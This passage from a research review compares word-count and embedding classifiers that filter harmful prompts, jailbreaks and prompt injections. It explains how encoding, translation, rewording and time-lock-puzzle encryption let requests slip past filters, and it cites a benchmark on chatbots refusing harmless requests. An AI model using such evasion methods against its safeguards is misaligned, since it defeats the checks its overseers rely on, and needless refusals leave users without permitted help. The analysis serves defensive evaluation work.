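The developers explain that the filter averages the vectors of all tokens, so a harmful request still dominates the embedding when someone adds meaningless characters. But an undecoded message has an embedding similar to those of harmless texts. The 100 percent result for encoded prompts therefore depends on a decoding step before the embedding model, and it covers only the one encoding that this step can reverse. For divided prompts, the developers suggest that the harmless frame moves the embedding between the harmful and harmless groups.

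The threshold has to be set very precisely to catch the divided prompts. The filter caught all 60 at 0.03, but only 75 percent at 0.04, 33 percent at 0.06 and none at 0.07. The developers found the 0.03 threshold using the same 60 prompts. Some of their figures also conflict, because they report that most of these prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, and a filter set at 0.03 would miss scores that low.

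No harmless prompt reportedly scored above 0.027. But at a threshold of 0.25, the same classifier had a precision of 95.2 percent and a true positive rate of 95.9 percent. If those figures come from the full test set of 2,568 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, they imply that about 124 harmless prompts scored at least 0.25. The claim that a threshold of 0.03 catches every divided prompt with no false positives therefore needs independent confirmation.

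The full test set also included 800 harmful prompts in Bengali. A true positive rate of 95.9 percent means about 105 misses. Even if all of them were in Bengali, the filter would have caught at least 86 percent of the Bengali prompts with an embedding model made for English. But the set had no harmless Bengali prompts for comparison, so the filter may simply have flagged the unfamiliar script. The developers treat the Bengali results as preliminary and list translation and paraphrase among the attacks they have yet to test. Their samples of altered prompts are also small. A filter that misses 5 percent of a family still has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 60 examples.

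### Sparse features that do not stand for words

A probe can narrow the gap between filter and chatbot because its input comes from a model that can interpret the message. Several research groups have tried to improve probes with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates an activation vector h by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ...

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a learned pattern of activations called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. One autoencoder in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public set of autoencoders for the Qwen language models, turns 4,096 activations into about 64,000 strengths, of which at most 100 are non-zero. The vector of strengths is as sparse as a word-count vector, but its positions stand for patterns in the model's activations,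 so two texts with no words in common can produce the same pattern.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained logistic regressions to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, using either raw activations or sparse features. On a test set containing prompts that were encoded or translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, ROC-AUC was 0.96 with sparse features and 0.90 with raw activations. Text-message spelling also changed the raw-activation classifier's classification of a harmless question about pneumonia, but not the sparse-feature classifier's.

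A word-count classifier would have a ROC-AUC of 0.5 on prompts that contain none of its known features. Bricken and colleagues did not test one, but their own features were sparse and still worked on translated and encoded prompts. Word counts therefore fail on such prompts because their fixed vocabulary ties each position in the vector to a particular string, not because they are sparse.

The advantage of autoencoder features over raw activations is less certain. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat their note like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. On another test set, their "human" set, raw activations did slightly better. Their autoencoder was also trained on extra biology text.

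The comparison may also have used a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues took the highest value of each feature across all tokens and did the same with raw activations, although a single raw activation seldom has a clear meaning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 60 datasets. Sparse features pooled this way beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6 percent of the datasets. The share fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines also included a probe that learned how much weight to give each token.

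Learned features can also depend on particular words, and those that do have much the same weakness as entries in a word list. In the same study, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

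In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI trained probes to detect harassment and violence in English passages and tested them on other languages. Among probes that did equally well on English, those that used sparse autoencoder features did worse on the other languages than plain probes on raw activations. The autoencoder had no extra training on task-related text, which may partly explain why the result differs from Anthropic's.

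Tillman and Mossing had more success with a prompted probe, which adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and uses the model's activations at the end of the question. The prompted probe always did at least as well as a plain one across two subjects and two kinds of unfamiliar data, one of which was text in other languages. However, it takes more compute, because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached.

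Transfer between languages is often partial. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested toxicity classifiers in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. Classifiers did best when trained on the language they were tested in, and those trained on English were moderately less accurate in the other languages. *Qwen-Scope* found that toxicity features overlap only partly between languages, but enough to be useful. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether models represent a question as answerable. Sparse features transferred unevenly between datasets, and results for plain probes also varied widely.

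Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found stronger evidence for plain probes. They trained probes to detect harmful intent and tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Plain probes were nearly perfect, while probes that used about 20 sparse autoencoder features did distinctly worse. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A plain probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's approximation of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information. For requests in an unfamiliar form, the model's ability to interpret them therefore seems more important than a sparse representation of its activations.

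### A limit on filters weaker than the model

Most filters run outside the chatbot and use far less computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that developers cannot always build an efficient prompt filter of this kind. In the proof, developers can query the model while training the filter but cannot access the model's weights. The filter must run much faster than the model and accept most prompts from a harmless source that can produce many different ones.

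The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set number of steps to solve, even with many processors. The version in the paper computes

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known method is to start with r and square it t times. Anyone who knows them can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. With the shortcut, the exponent 1,024 becomes 24, and 2²⁴ mod 55 is also 16 but takes only five multiplications. Real puzzles use enormous primes, and t can be large enough to exceed any time limit on the filter.

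In the proof, the sender encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. A generator of harmless prompts normally uses random numbers to choose its words, and the sender replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look equally random. The model works backwards from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request. A filter without time for t steps can't distinguish the resulting prompt from a harmless one, whether the filter uses word counts, embeddings or any other representation.

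The theorem shows that such a model exists for every harmless source of this kind. It doesn't show that any current chatbot behaves this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may seem contrived. They answer that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. This history is a reason for caution, but the failures in experiments have a simpler cause. *Reflex-Guard* missed undecoded prompts because its embedding model could not interpret them, although a small program could decode them almost instantly. Developers can add a decoding step to a filter like this, whereas the filter in the theorem fails because it lacks computing time.

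Ball and colleagues prove further results for models that cooperate with the sender. Even a filter with more computing time than the model can fail if the model and sender share a secret key, or if the model has published a key for encrypting messages to it. They also prove that the limit applies to filters that rewrite prompts, if a hidden watermark in the text can survive the changes.

The main theorem does not cover a guard model as powerful as the chatbot. Ball and colleagues object that an operator with such a guard model would not need the untrusted chatbot, and would still have to make sure the guard model itself was safe. The objection that such a guard model would be too expensive to run is weaker in practice, because it only has to return a short verdict, while a chatbot may write several pages.

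Checking the chatbot's answers avoids part of the problem. If harm is easy to recognise in an answer, the request's disguise doesn't matter, and Ball and colleagues consider an output filter trivial to build. Their impossibility result for output filters uses a constructed measure of harm that depends on a puzzle hidden in the answer. A more realistic difficulty is an answer whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. The original problem can also return if the chatbot encodes its answer.

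Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, but they do not prove that it is enough. The model in their proof has to decrypt the request before acting on it, so the decrypted request must exist somewhere in its computation. A probe would still need to use the right activations at the right time. If a chatbot decodes a request only while writing its answer, a probe at the end of the prompt would miss it.

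## Sparse and dense classifiers trained and tested on the same data

Many of the experiments described so far tested only one kind of representation or compared classifiers trained on different texts. If a guard model catches a request that a word-count filter misses, the difference may come from its training data rather than its embedding. To separate the two, researchers have to train a sparse and a dense classifier on the same examples and give both the same test. Only a few studies of harmful prompts have done this, and most of their tests did not measure robustness to rewording.

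### Five classifiers and 694 prompts

Akinrele and Gowda pooled three public collections: AdvBench, a set of harmful requests; JailbreakBench, which has harmful and harmless requests on similar subjects; and a set of prompt injections from the company Deepset. They drew 694 texts for training (504 attacks and 190 harmless texts), 149 for choosing thresholds and 149 for testing. They made three such splits, and the figures below are averages over them.

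They also tested every classifier on three sets from other sources, each half harmful and half harmless. One combines 384 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with 384 everyday instructions from Alpaca. Another combines 339 injections with 339 harmless prompts from NotInject, whose creators deliberately included words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". The largest, the Qualifire benchmark, has 3,986 prompts, and its harmless ones were not designed to include such words.

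The sparse classifiers were the TF-IDF model described in the first section and a version of it with added flags. These flags are yes-or-no features the researchers wrote by hand for phrases such as an order to disregard the rules. The dense classifiers were a logistic regression on frozen BGE embeddings and two fine-tuned encoders. The table gives macro-F1.

| Classifier | Same sources as training | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
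|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| TF-IDF with flags | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| BGE embeddings | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The dense classifiers were clearly better on the first two test sets. On HarmBench and Alpaca, TF-IDF scored 0.50, about the same as random guessing. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it caught 11 percent of the harmful requests in that set, while BGE caught 19 percent and RoBERTa 44 percent.

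Comparing TF-IDF with BGE best shows the effect of the representation, because both classifiers used logistic regression and the same training texts. Replacing TF-IDF features with BGE embeddings raised macro-F1 by 0.22 on HarmBench and Alpaca. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored only 0.03 higher than BGE, but its detection rate at the strict limit was more than twice as high.

Akinrele and Gowda included BGE partly to find out whether embeddings handle paraphrase better. Their tests can't show whether they do, because none of the test prompts is a paraphrase of a training prompt. HarmBench differs from the training data in subject, style and wording, and the harmless half of the test changed too. An embedding may have helped with any of these differences.

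### Ranking errors and threshold errors

A low macro-F1 can have two quite different causes. The classifier may give many harmful texts lower scores than harmless ones, which is a ranking error, and no threshold can repair it. Or it may rank the texts well while its threshold sits in the wrong place. ROC-AUC depends on the ranking alone, so comparing it with macro-F1 helps to tell the two apart. These are the ROC-AUC figures for the same tests:

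| Classifier | Same sources as training | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| TF-IDF with flags | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| BGE embeddings | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

On texts from familiar sources, TF-IDF's ROC-AUC was 0.90, only 0.03 below BGE's, but its macro-F1 was 0.23 lower. Its accuracy was 60 percent, whereas labeling every text an attack would have given 73 percent, since 109 of the 149 test texts were attacks. With accuracy and macro-F1 both at 0.60, the classifier must have flagged very few of the 40 harmless texts and missed about half of the attacks, so its threshold was too high. With the same scores and a threshold low enough to flag four harmless texts, it would have caught 68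 percent of the attacks, for a macro-F1 of about 0.72. The badly placed threshold therefore explains at least a third of TF-IDF's gap to RoBERTa.

On HarmBench and Alpaca, the ranking itself broke down. TF-IDF's ROC-AUC fell by 0.22, twice as much as BGE's or RoBERTa's.

The Qualifire results show a threshold problem in the dense classifiers. BGE had a higher macro-F1 than RoBERTa (0.72 against 0.64), but RoBERTa ranked the prompts better and, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, caught 10 percent of attacks compared with BGE's 6 percent. The threshold that suited RoBERTa on familiar texts was wrong for the new ones. Fine-tuned encoders seem prone to this problem. In *PIDS-Bench*, which also chose thresholds on validation data, DeBERTa's threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs that differed only in random seed.

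Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration causes most of the trouble at strict false positive limits. A classifier is well calibrated if, say, 80 percent of the texts it scores at 0.8 are attacks. They suggest temperature scaling as a possible remedy but acknowledge that they did not measure calibration. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, however, and the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate depends only on that order. It could help an operator place the threshold, but it couldn't raise RoBERTa's 44 percent detection rate on HarmBench, because that threshold was already fitted to the test set.

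### The test that word counts won

TF-IDF outperformed the other methods on the set with harmless prompts that look like attacks. Its ROC-AUC of 0.92 was also the highest, so a lucky choice of threshold can't explain the result. Akinrele and Gowda argue that the injections in this set contain distinctive override vocabulary, which simple word counts can pick up. They treat this as a peculiarity of the dataset and don't claim that TF-IDF generalises better.

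That explanation seems incomplete, because adding the flags, which detect this kind of vocabulary, lowered macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.62 and cut the detection rate at 1 percent false positives from 23 percent to 1 percent. The flags had improved the ranking on HarmBench and Alpaca, where few harmless prompts mention ignoring anything.

One reason may be that a flag adds more to a prompt's score than a single word does. If the TF-IDF vectors are scaled to a length of 1, as they are by default in scikit-learn, each word in a prompt of 25 different words has a value of around 0.2. A flag has a value of 1 regardless of the prompt's length. With equal weights, one flag would raise a harmless prompt's score about five times as much as one suspicious word would. NotInject's harmless prompts contain trigger words chosen to set off detectors, so they would often trip such flags.

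Plain TF-IDF may have separated the two halves of the set by features unrelated to attacks. The injections came from one collection and the harmless prompts from another, written by a language model, so the two probably differ in topic and in their use of ordinary words. TF-IDF did not do as well on Qualifire. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) documents a related weakness in a TF-IDF detector for chatbot answers, which had learned to recognise an instructional style more than harmful intent.

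BGE did worst on the NotInject set, with a ROC-AUC of 0.65, and caught 1 percent of its injections at the strict limit. Sentence embeddings tend to place texts on the same topic near each other, and a harmless question about ignoring an instruction is close in topic to a real injection. Fine-tuning helped, but not reliably. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, DeBERTa caught an average of 60 percent of the injections, with a standard deviation of 37 points over the three splits, so its success depended heavily on which 694 texts it had trained on.

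Akinrele and Gowda also tested a more elaborate set of hand-written rules, which scores prompts for signs of an attempt to override instructions. Combining the total score with RoBERTa's output raised the detection rate on HarmBench from 44 to 46 percent, but lowered ROC-AUC on the NotInject set from 0.83 to 0.74.

Training on more data does not guarantee a better result on this set. The researchers tested ProtectAI's off-the-shelf DeBERTa detector, distributed with the LLM Guard toolkit, without training it further. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 on Qualifire, close to the best of their own classifiers. On NotInject it scored 0.45 and caught 0.3 percent of the injections at a 5 percent false positive rate.

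*PIDS-Bench* also compares sparse and dense classifiers trained on the same data, and they made different kinds of errors. On legal texts, TF-IDF caught as many attacks as before but flagged 25 percent of the harmless prompts. On code, DistilBERT caught only 43.5 percent of the attacks. The representation made little difference on harmless prompts about security from public collections. Even at the most favourable thresholds, TF-IDF flagged 24 percent of them, DeBERTa 23 percent and DistilBERT 28 percent.

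### A word-count filter with 93 percent accuracy

Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, report a much better result for word counts. They collected 30,937 prompts, of which 18,701 were jailbreaks, 2,100 were injections and 10,136 were harmless. After cleaning the text, they trained a linear SVM on TF-IDF vectors of more than 28,000 of these prompts, and it classified the remaining 2,000 or so with 93.4 percent accuracy. They call the filter "semantic", although it adds up word weights like any other linear classifier on TF-IDF.

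Part of the improvement over Akinrele and Gowda's TF-IDF classifier probably comes from training on 40 times as many texts. But the test was also easier. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, and although no prompt appeared in both sets, close variants could have. Some of the jailbreaks came from an automatic attack generator and may resemble one another. Rao and colleagues also removed harmless prompts that could plausibly be mistaken for attacks, the kind NotInject deliberately includes.

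They describe the filter as robust to many forms of obfuscation, but they did not test it on altered versions of prompts it had caught. The 93.4 percent is an in-distribution result and does not measure how the filter responds to paraphrase or obfuscation.

Their other figures are easy to misread, because they count harmless prompts as the positive class.

| Filter | Harmless prompts allowed ("sensitivity") | Attacks blocked ("specificity") | Accuracy |
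|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with SVM | 87.0% | 96.5% | 93.4% |
| Two ready-made classifiers | 94.5% | 50.6% | 65.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 97.8% | 4.6% | 35.1% |

Rao and colleagues mistakenly cite the filter's specificity of 96.5 percent as evidence that it rarely blocks harmless prompts. Under their own definition, specificity is the share of attacks blocked. The filter blocked 13 percent of the harmless prompts. The accuracy confirms this reading. If harmless prompts make up 32.8 percent of the test, as they do in the whole collection, accuracy should be 0.328 × 87.0 + 0.672 × 96.5, or 93.4 percent.

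The same mistake affects the comparison with ShieldGemma, Google's guard model. ShieldGemma allowed nearly every prompt, but Rao and colleagues write that it blocks most inputs, including harmless ones. Its accuracy of 35.1 percent is only slightly better than the 32.8 percent that a filter would get by allowing every prompt.

ShieldGemma is a poor comparison for this task. Google trained it to judge whether content breaks rules on subjects such as harassment or dangerous advice, and a prompt injection, such as an order to disregard an application's instructions, may break none of them. The SVM was trained on thousands of prompts like those in the test. The difference in task explains only part of the result, since injections made up a tenth of the attacks and many jailbreaks are requests for harmful content. ShieldGemma may also need a lower threshold. It did badly in Pinneri and Louizos's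 tests as well.

The claimed speedup, from 450 seconds to 47, is between a series of four filters that included ShieldGemma and a series of three that included the SVM, so it doesn't compare the two models directly either. To learn anything about representations from this collection, someone would have to train an embedding classifier on the same 28,000 prompts.

### Two embedding models at very few false positives

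Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, trained sparse and dense classifiers on the same prompts. They used 1,400 jailbreaks from the TrustLLM benchmark and 4,500 harmless prompts that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia text. The test sets came from other sources: 269 jailbreaks that people had shared online, 577 new ones, and 2,000 harmless questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. A group of cooperating language models wrote the new jailbreaks, starting from known ones and trying different strategies.

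The researchers paired TF-IDF and two embedding models, MiniLM and OpenAI's ada-2, each with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They set the thresholds so that more than 99 percent of flags were correct, and reported F1. The table's figures for the share of jailbreaks caught are calculated from F1, assuming a precision of 0.99.

| Representation | Known jailbreaks, F1 | Share caught | New jailbreaks, F1 | Share caught |
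|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.20 | 11% | 0.41 | 26% |
| MiniLM | 0.76 | 62% | 0.74 | 59% |
| ada-2 | 0.85 | 74% | 0.67 | 51% |

A precision of 0.99 is a very strict setting. When ada-2 caught about 200 of the 269 known jailbreaks, it could wrongly flag only two of the 2,000 questions, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The embeddings did far better than TF-IDF on both sets.

The random forest may explain part of the gap. Siska and Sankaran chose it because it was the only classifier that reached this precision with their method, which measures a small language model's attention to the operator's instructions while it processes a prompt. Linear classifiers are the usual choice for word counts. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and nearly every feature in a TF-IDF vector is zero for nearly every text. It would have been fairer to tune a suitable classifier for each representation.

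The new jailbreaks are closer to paraphrases than anything in Akinrele and Gowda's tests, but they often change the attack's strategy as well as its wording. If they were plain paraphrases, TF-IDF should have caught a smaller share of them than of the originals, but it caught more than twice the share. Language models wrote both the training jailbreaks and the new test jailbreaks, while people wrote many of the known ones, so a similar style may have helped TF-IDF. Of the two embedding models, the larger one, which did better on known jailbreaks, lost 23 points on the new ones, while MiniLM lost 3.

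### Earlier detectors built on embeddings

Two studies from 2024 helped make embedding classifiers popular for this task. Neither reports a word-count baseline, so they can't show how much the embeddings contributed.

In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) combined four embedding models with several classifiers. They argue that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts use similar words but have different embeddings. Their best detector, a random forest, had an F1 of 0.83 on held-out prompts from the training sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations that contains some jailbreaks, its F1 fell to 0.28 because it missed 81 percent of the jailbreaks. Meta's first Prompt Guard scored 0.53 on ToxicChat.

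The same detector scored 0.96 on a third set, JailbreakHub, which Galinkin and Sablotny consider the most realistic test. However, JailbreakHub comes from the researchers who also supplied most of the training data, so the detector had probably seen many of its prompts. Training used 80 percent of the combined data. If the detector recognised every jailbreak it had trained on and missed 21.9 percent of the rest, as in its own test, it would miss 4.4 percent of JailbreakHub, close to the reported 4.35 percent. This could be a coincidence, since their second detector shows no such match, but the higher score on a supposedly separate set than on held-out data still needs an explanation.

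Ayub and Majumdar, in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, used 467,057 prompts, of which 23.5 percent were malicious. They split the prompts at random and tested three embedding models. The best combination, OpenAI embeddings with a random forest, had an F1 of 0.868 but a ROC-AUC of only 0.764.

Those two figures can't both measure how well the detector identifies malicious prompts. A detector that caught 87 percent of them with a precision of 0.867 would flag about 4 percent of harmless prompts, and its ROC-AUC would be at least 0.87 × 0.96, or 0.83. The F1 makes sense if it treats harmless prompts as the positive class or averages both classes in proportion to their size. In either case, the detector caught only about 57 percent of the malicious prompts.

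The study's comparison with existing detectors has a similar problem. One detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.50, which is chance level, so about 24 percent of its flags should have been correct. Its reported precision is instead 76 percent, which is also the share of harmless prompts in the data.

### Changed datasets and changed texts

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) tests robustness to obfuscation by altering scam text messages that a classifier handles well and counting how many it then misses. Scores near 1 mean near-total failure. Under heavy changes to characters, including look-alike letters, two TF-IDF classifiers scored 0.95 (random forest) and 0.99 (XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting), while a neural network with word embeddings scored 0.49.

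Replacing telling words with words from another language had a less uniform effect. Of the two classifiers built on TF-IDF, the random forest scored 0.70 and XGBoost 0.25, which was close to the 0.27 of the neural network built on embeddings. XGBoost probably spread its decisions over more words, as the evenly weighted spam filters did.

| Study | Test texts | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
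| Akinrele and Gowda | Prompts from three other collections | Change of dataset |
| Rao and colleagues | Held-out prompts from the training collection | In-distribution accuracy |
| Siska and Sankaran | Known jailbreaks from another source | Change of dataset |
| Siska and Sankaran | New jailbreaks based on the known ones | Change of strategy, wording and source together |
| Galinkin and Sablotny | Held-out prompts, and ToxicChat | In-distribution accuracy, and change of dataset |
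| Ayub and Majumdar | Random fifth of one large pool | In-distribution accuracy |
| *PIDS-Bench* | Separate sets for each kind of stress | Obfuscation, change of domain and false positives, each separately |
| *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* | Altered scam messages | Obfuscation and mixed languages |

None of these studies isolates the effect of paraphrase. Embeddings did better on HarmBench and on jailbreaks shared online, where the wording is new, so they plausibly also help with paraphrase. We can't tell how much from these results, because the new datasets also differ in topic, length and style, and the NotInject results show that such differences can favour either representation.

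### Designing a fair comparison

Gupta's accounting study comes closest to the right method because only the representation changed between runs. It also scored repeated and novel text separately, which helped in judging larger models. A fine-tuned DistilBERT was 24.4 points more accurate on repeated descriptions than on novel ones, a gap as wide as the TF-IDF lookup's. For harmful prompts, the equivalent precaution is to keep all variants of a prompt on the same side of the train-test split. *PIDS-Bench* does this by grouping prompts into families that share an origin.

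The test itself should pair every harmful prompt with a paraphrase that people have checked for meaning. With the threshold fixed in advance, the loss caused by rewording is then:

loss = true positive rate on the originals − true positive rate on their paraphrases

Suppose a TF-IDF classifier catches 80 of 100 original prompts and 40 of their paraphrases, while an embedding classifier catches 90 and 70. The embedding classifier leads by 10 points on the originals and by 30 on the paraphrases. Its detection rate drops by 20 points under paraphrase and the TF-IDF classifier's drops by 40, so 20 of the 30 points come from better resistance to paraphrase.

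Harmless prompts need to be paraphrased and obfuscated in the same way as harmful ones. If only the harmful prompts are altered, a classifier can score well by detecting the alteration, and a rise in false positives goes unnoticed. Training each classifier on several samples of the data is also worthwhile, because DeBERTa's results varied so much between splits.

Comparing classifiers at a false positive rate of 1 percent requires far more harmless prompts than most of these studies used. If a classifier's true rate is 1 percent, a test with 400 harmless prompts will produce four false positives on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so a measured rate of 0.5 or 1.5 percent would be common. With 10,000 harmless prompts, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about ten, so the measured rate would usually fall between 0.9 and 1.1 percent.

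## Surface cues in classifiers of both kinds

If every spam message in a training set began with "Dear friend" and no legitimate message did, a classifier could score perfectly by checking for the greeting. The greeting would be a surface cue, a feature of wording or format that correlates with the harmful label in the training data but doesn't make a text harmful. Both kinds of classifier can learn such a cue, but it is harder to spot in a dense one, which has no list of word weights to check.

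### From 98 percent to almost nothing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes detect harm or only surface cues. They ran prompts through seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and trained an SVM on the last layer's activations at the last token. Each training set combined one collection of harmless prompts with one of harmful prompts. Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

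They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives results for three of the seven models, in percent. Dolly is another set of everyday requests, so its column shows the share of harmless prompts that the probe correctly classified as harmless.

| Model | Harmful training set | Same sources | Dolly, passed | HarmBench, caught | AdvBench, caught |
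|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

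Using a larger model did not help. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama detected 0.5 percent of HarmBench, less than the probe on the smaller model.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and word n-grams from the same collections. Accuracy on held-out prompts ranged from 84 to 100 percent and was usually above 95. They suggest from this that probes may also rely on surface patterns. The inference is weak, because two classifiers can reach the same score on an easy test using different features. They report no naive Bayes results on unseen collections, where a difference might have appeared.

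The usual tests are too easy to distinguish sparse classifiers from dense ones. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that TF-IDF with logistic regression reached a ROC-AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data. On sentiment in the style of film reviews, where phrases like "not bad" matter, it reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method based on activations.

### Harmless content in the same sentences

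Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and a collection of harmless ones, then tested the probes on the altered prompts. The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of the altered prompts as harmless.

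GPT-4o then rephrased the altered prompts to remove their instructional phrasing. The share of prompts that the probes passed as harmless rose from 21–37 percent to 83–100 percent in the AdvBench and HarmBench versions. Since the content was harmless before and after, the change in phrasing must account for most of the difference.

GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and one of the examples it was given turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A language model could easily take "lauder" for a misspelling of "launder". Some of the altered prompts may therefore still have contained a hint of the harmful request, and rephrasing could have removed that hint along with the sentence frame.

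The experiment also lacks a control, because Wang and colleagues did not rephrase the original harmful prompts in the same way. If the probes had also classified those as harmless, it would show that they depended on the phrasing and missed the harm. If the probes had still flagged them, the phrasing would be only one of the things they had learned. The researchers also did not run naive Bayes on the altered prompts, so the test can't show which representation leads to more errors when a prompt uses a familiar sentence frame.

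Wang and colleagues' last test used XSTest, a set of prompts that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote to find chatbots that refuse harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording. For example, the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, and its unsafe partner is about killing a person. *XSTest* (2023) attributes needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain safety-related words. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts. They did not report results for the unsafe prompts, so it is unclear whether the probes gave those higher scores.

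### Questions against instructions

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They got similar results when they replaced the SVM with logistic regression or a small neural network, and when they used activations from other layers. But in all of these tests they used the same kind of training set, with one source for each label, so any difference between the two sources also predicts the label.

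ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", so a probe could separate them by sentence type alone. AdvBench and HarmBench contain mostly instructions, so that probe would classify them as harmless, like Alpaca. This would explain why detection fell close to zero, when even random guessing would catch about half of the harmful prompts. It might also explain some of the false positives on XSTest, where most prompts are questions.

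Sentence type can't be the whole explanation. Dolly includes many harmless questions, and the probes flagged only 5 to 21 percent of its prompts. When the harmful training prompts came from AdvBench, both classes consisted mostly of instructions, so the probes must have learned some narrower difference in phrasing.

A small calculation shows how a classifier can rely on a cue even if its representation also contains information about harm. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers. The first, f, is 5 for a question and −5 for an instruction. The second, h, is 1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one. In the training data, every harmful text is a question and every harmless text is an instruction. An SVM looks for the smallest weights that give harmful texts a score of at least 1 and harmless texts a score of −1 or less:

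minimise w_f² + w_h², subject to 5w_f + w_h ≥ 1

The solution is w_f = 5/26, or 0.19, and w_h = 1/26, or 0.04. Sentence type gets most of the weight because it separates the classes more widely. A harmful instruction scores −5 × 0.19 + 0.04, or about −0.92, so the classifier lets it through.

If the training data also include harmful instructions and harmless questions, the weights must satisfy a second condition, −5w_f + w_h ≥ 1. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are w_f = 0 and w_h = 1, and the classifier now gets all four kinds of text right. Adding these examples doesn't change the embedding. But if the embedding had no number for h, the classifier could learn nothing useful once they were added.

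For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people edited film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. Linear models trained on 1,700 original reviews were 80 percent accurate on other originals but 51 percent accurate on edited ones, which is chance level. Training on 19,000 originals helped only slightly. Adding the 1,700 edited reviews to those 19,000 significantly improved accuracy on edited reviews for every type of model, and accuracy on originals rose slightly.

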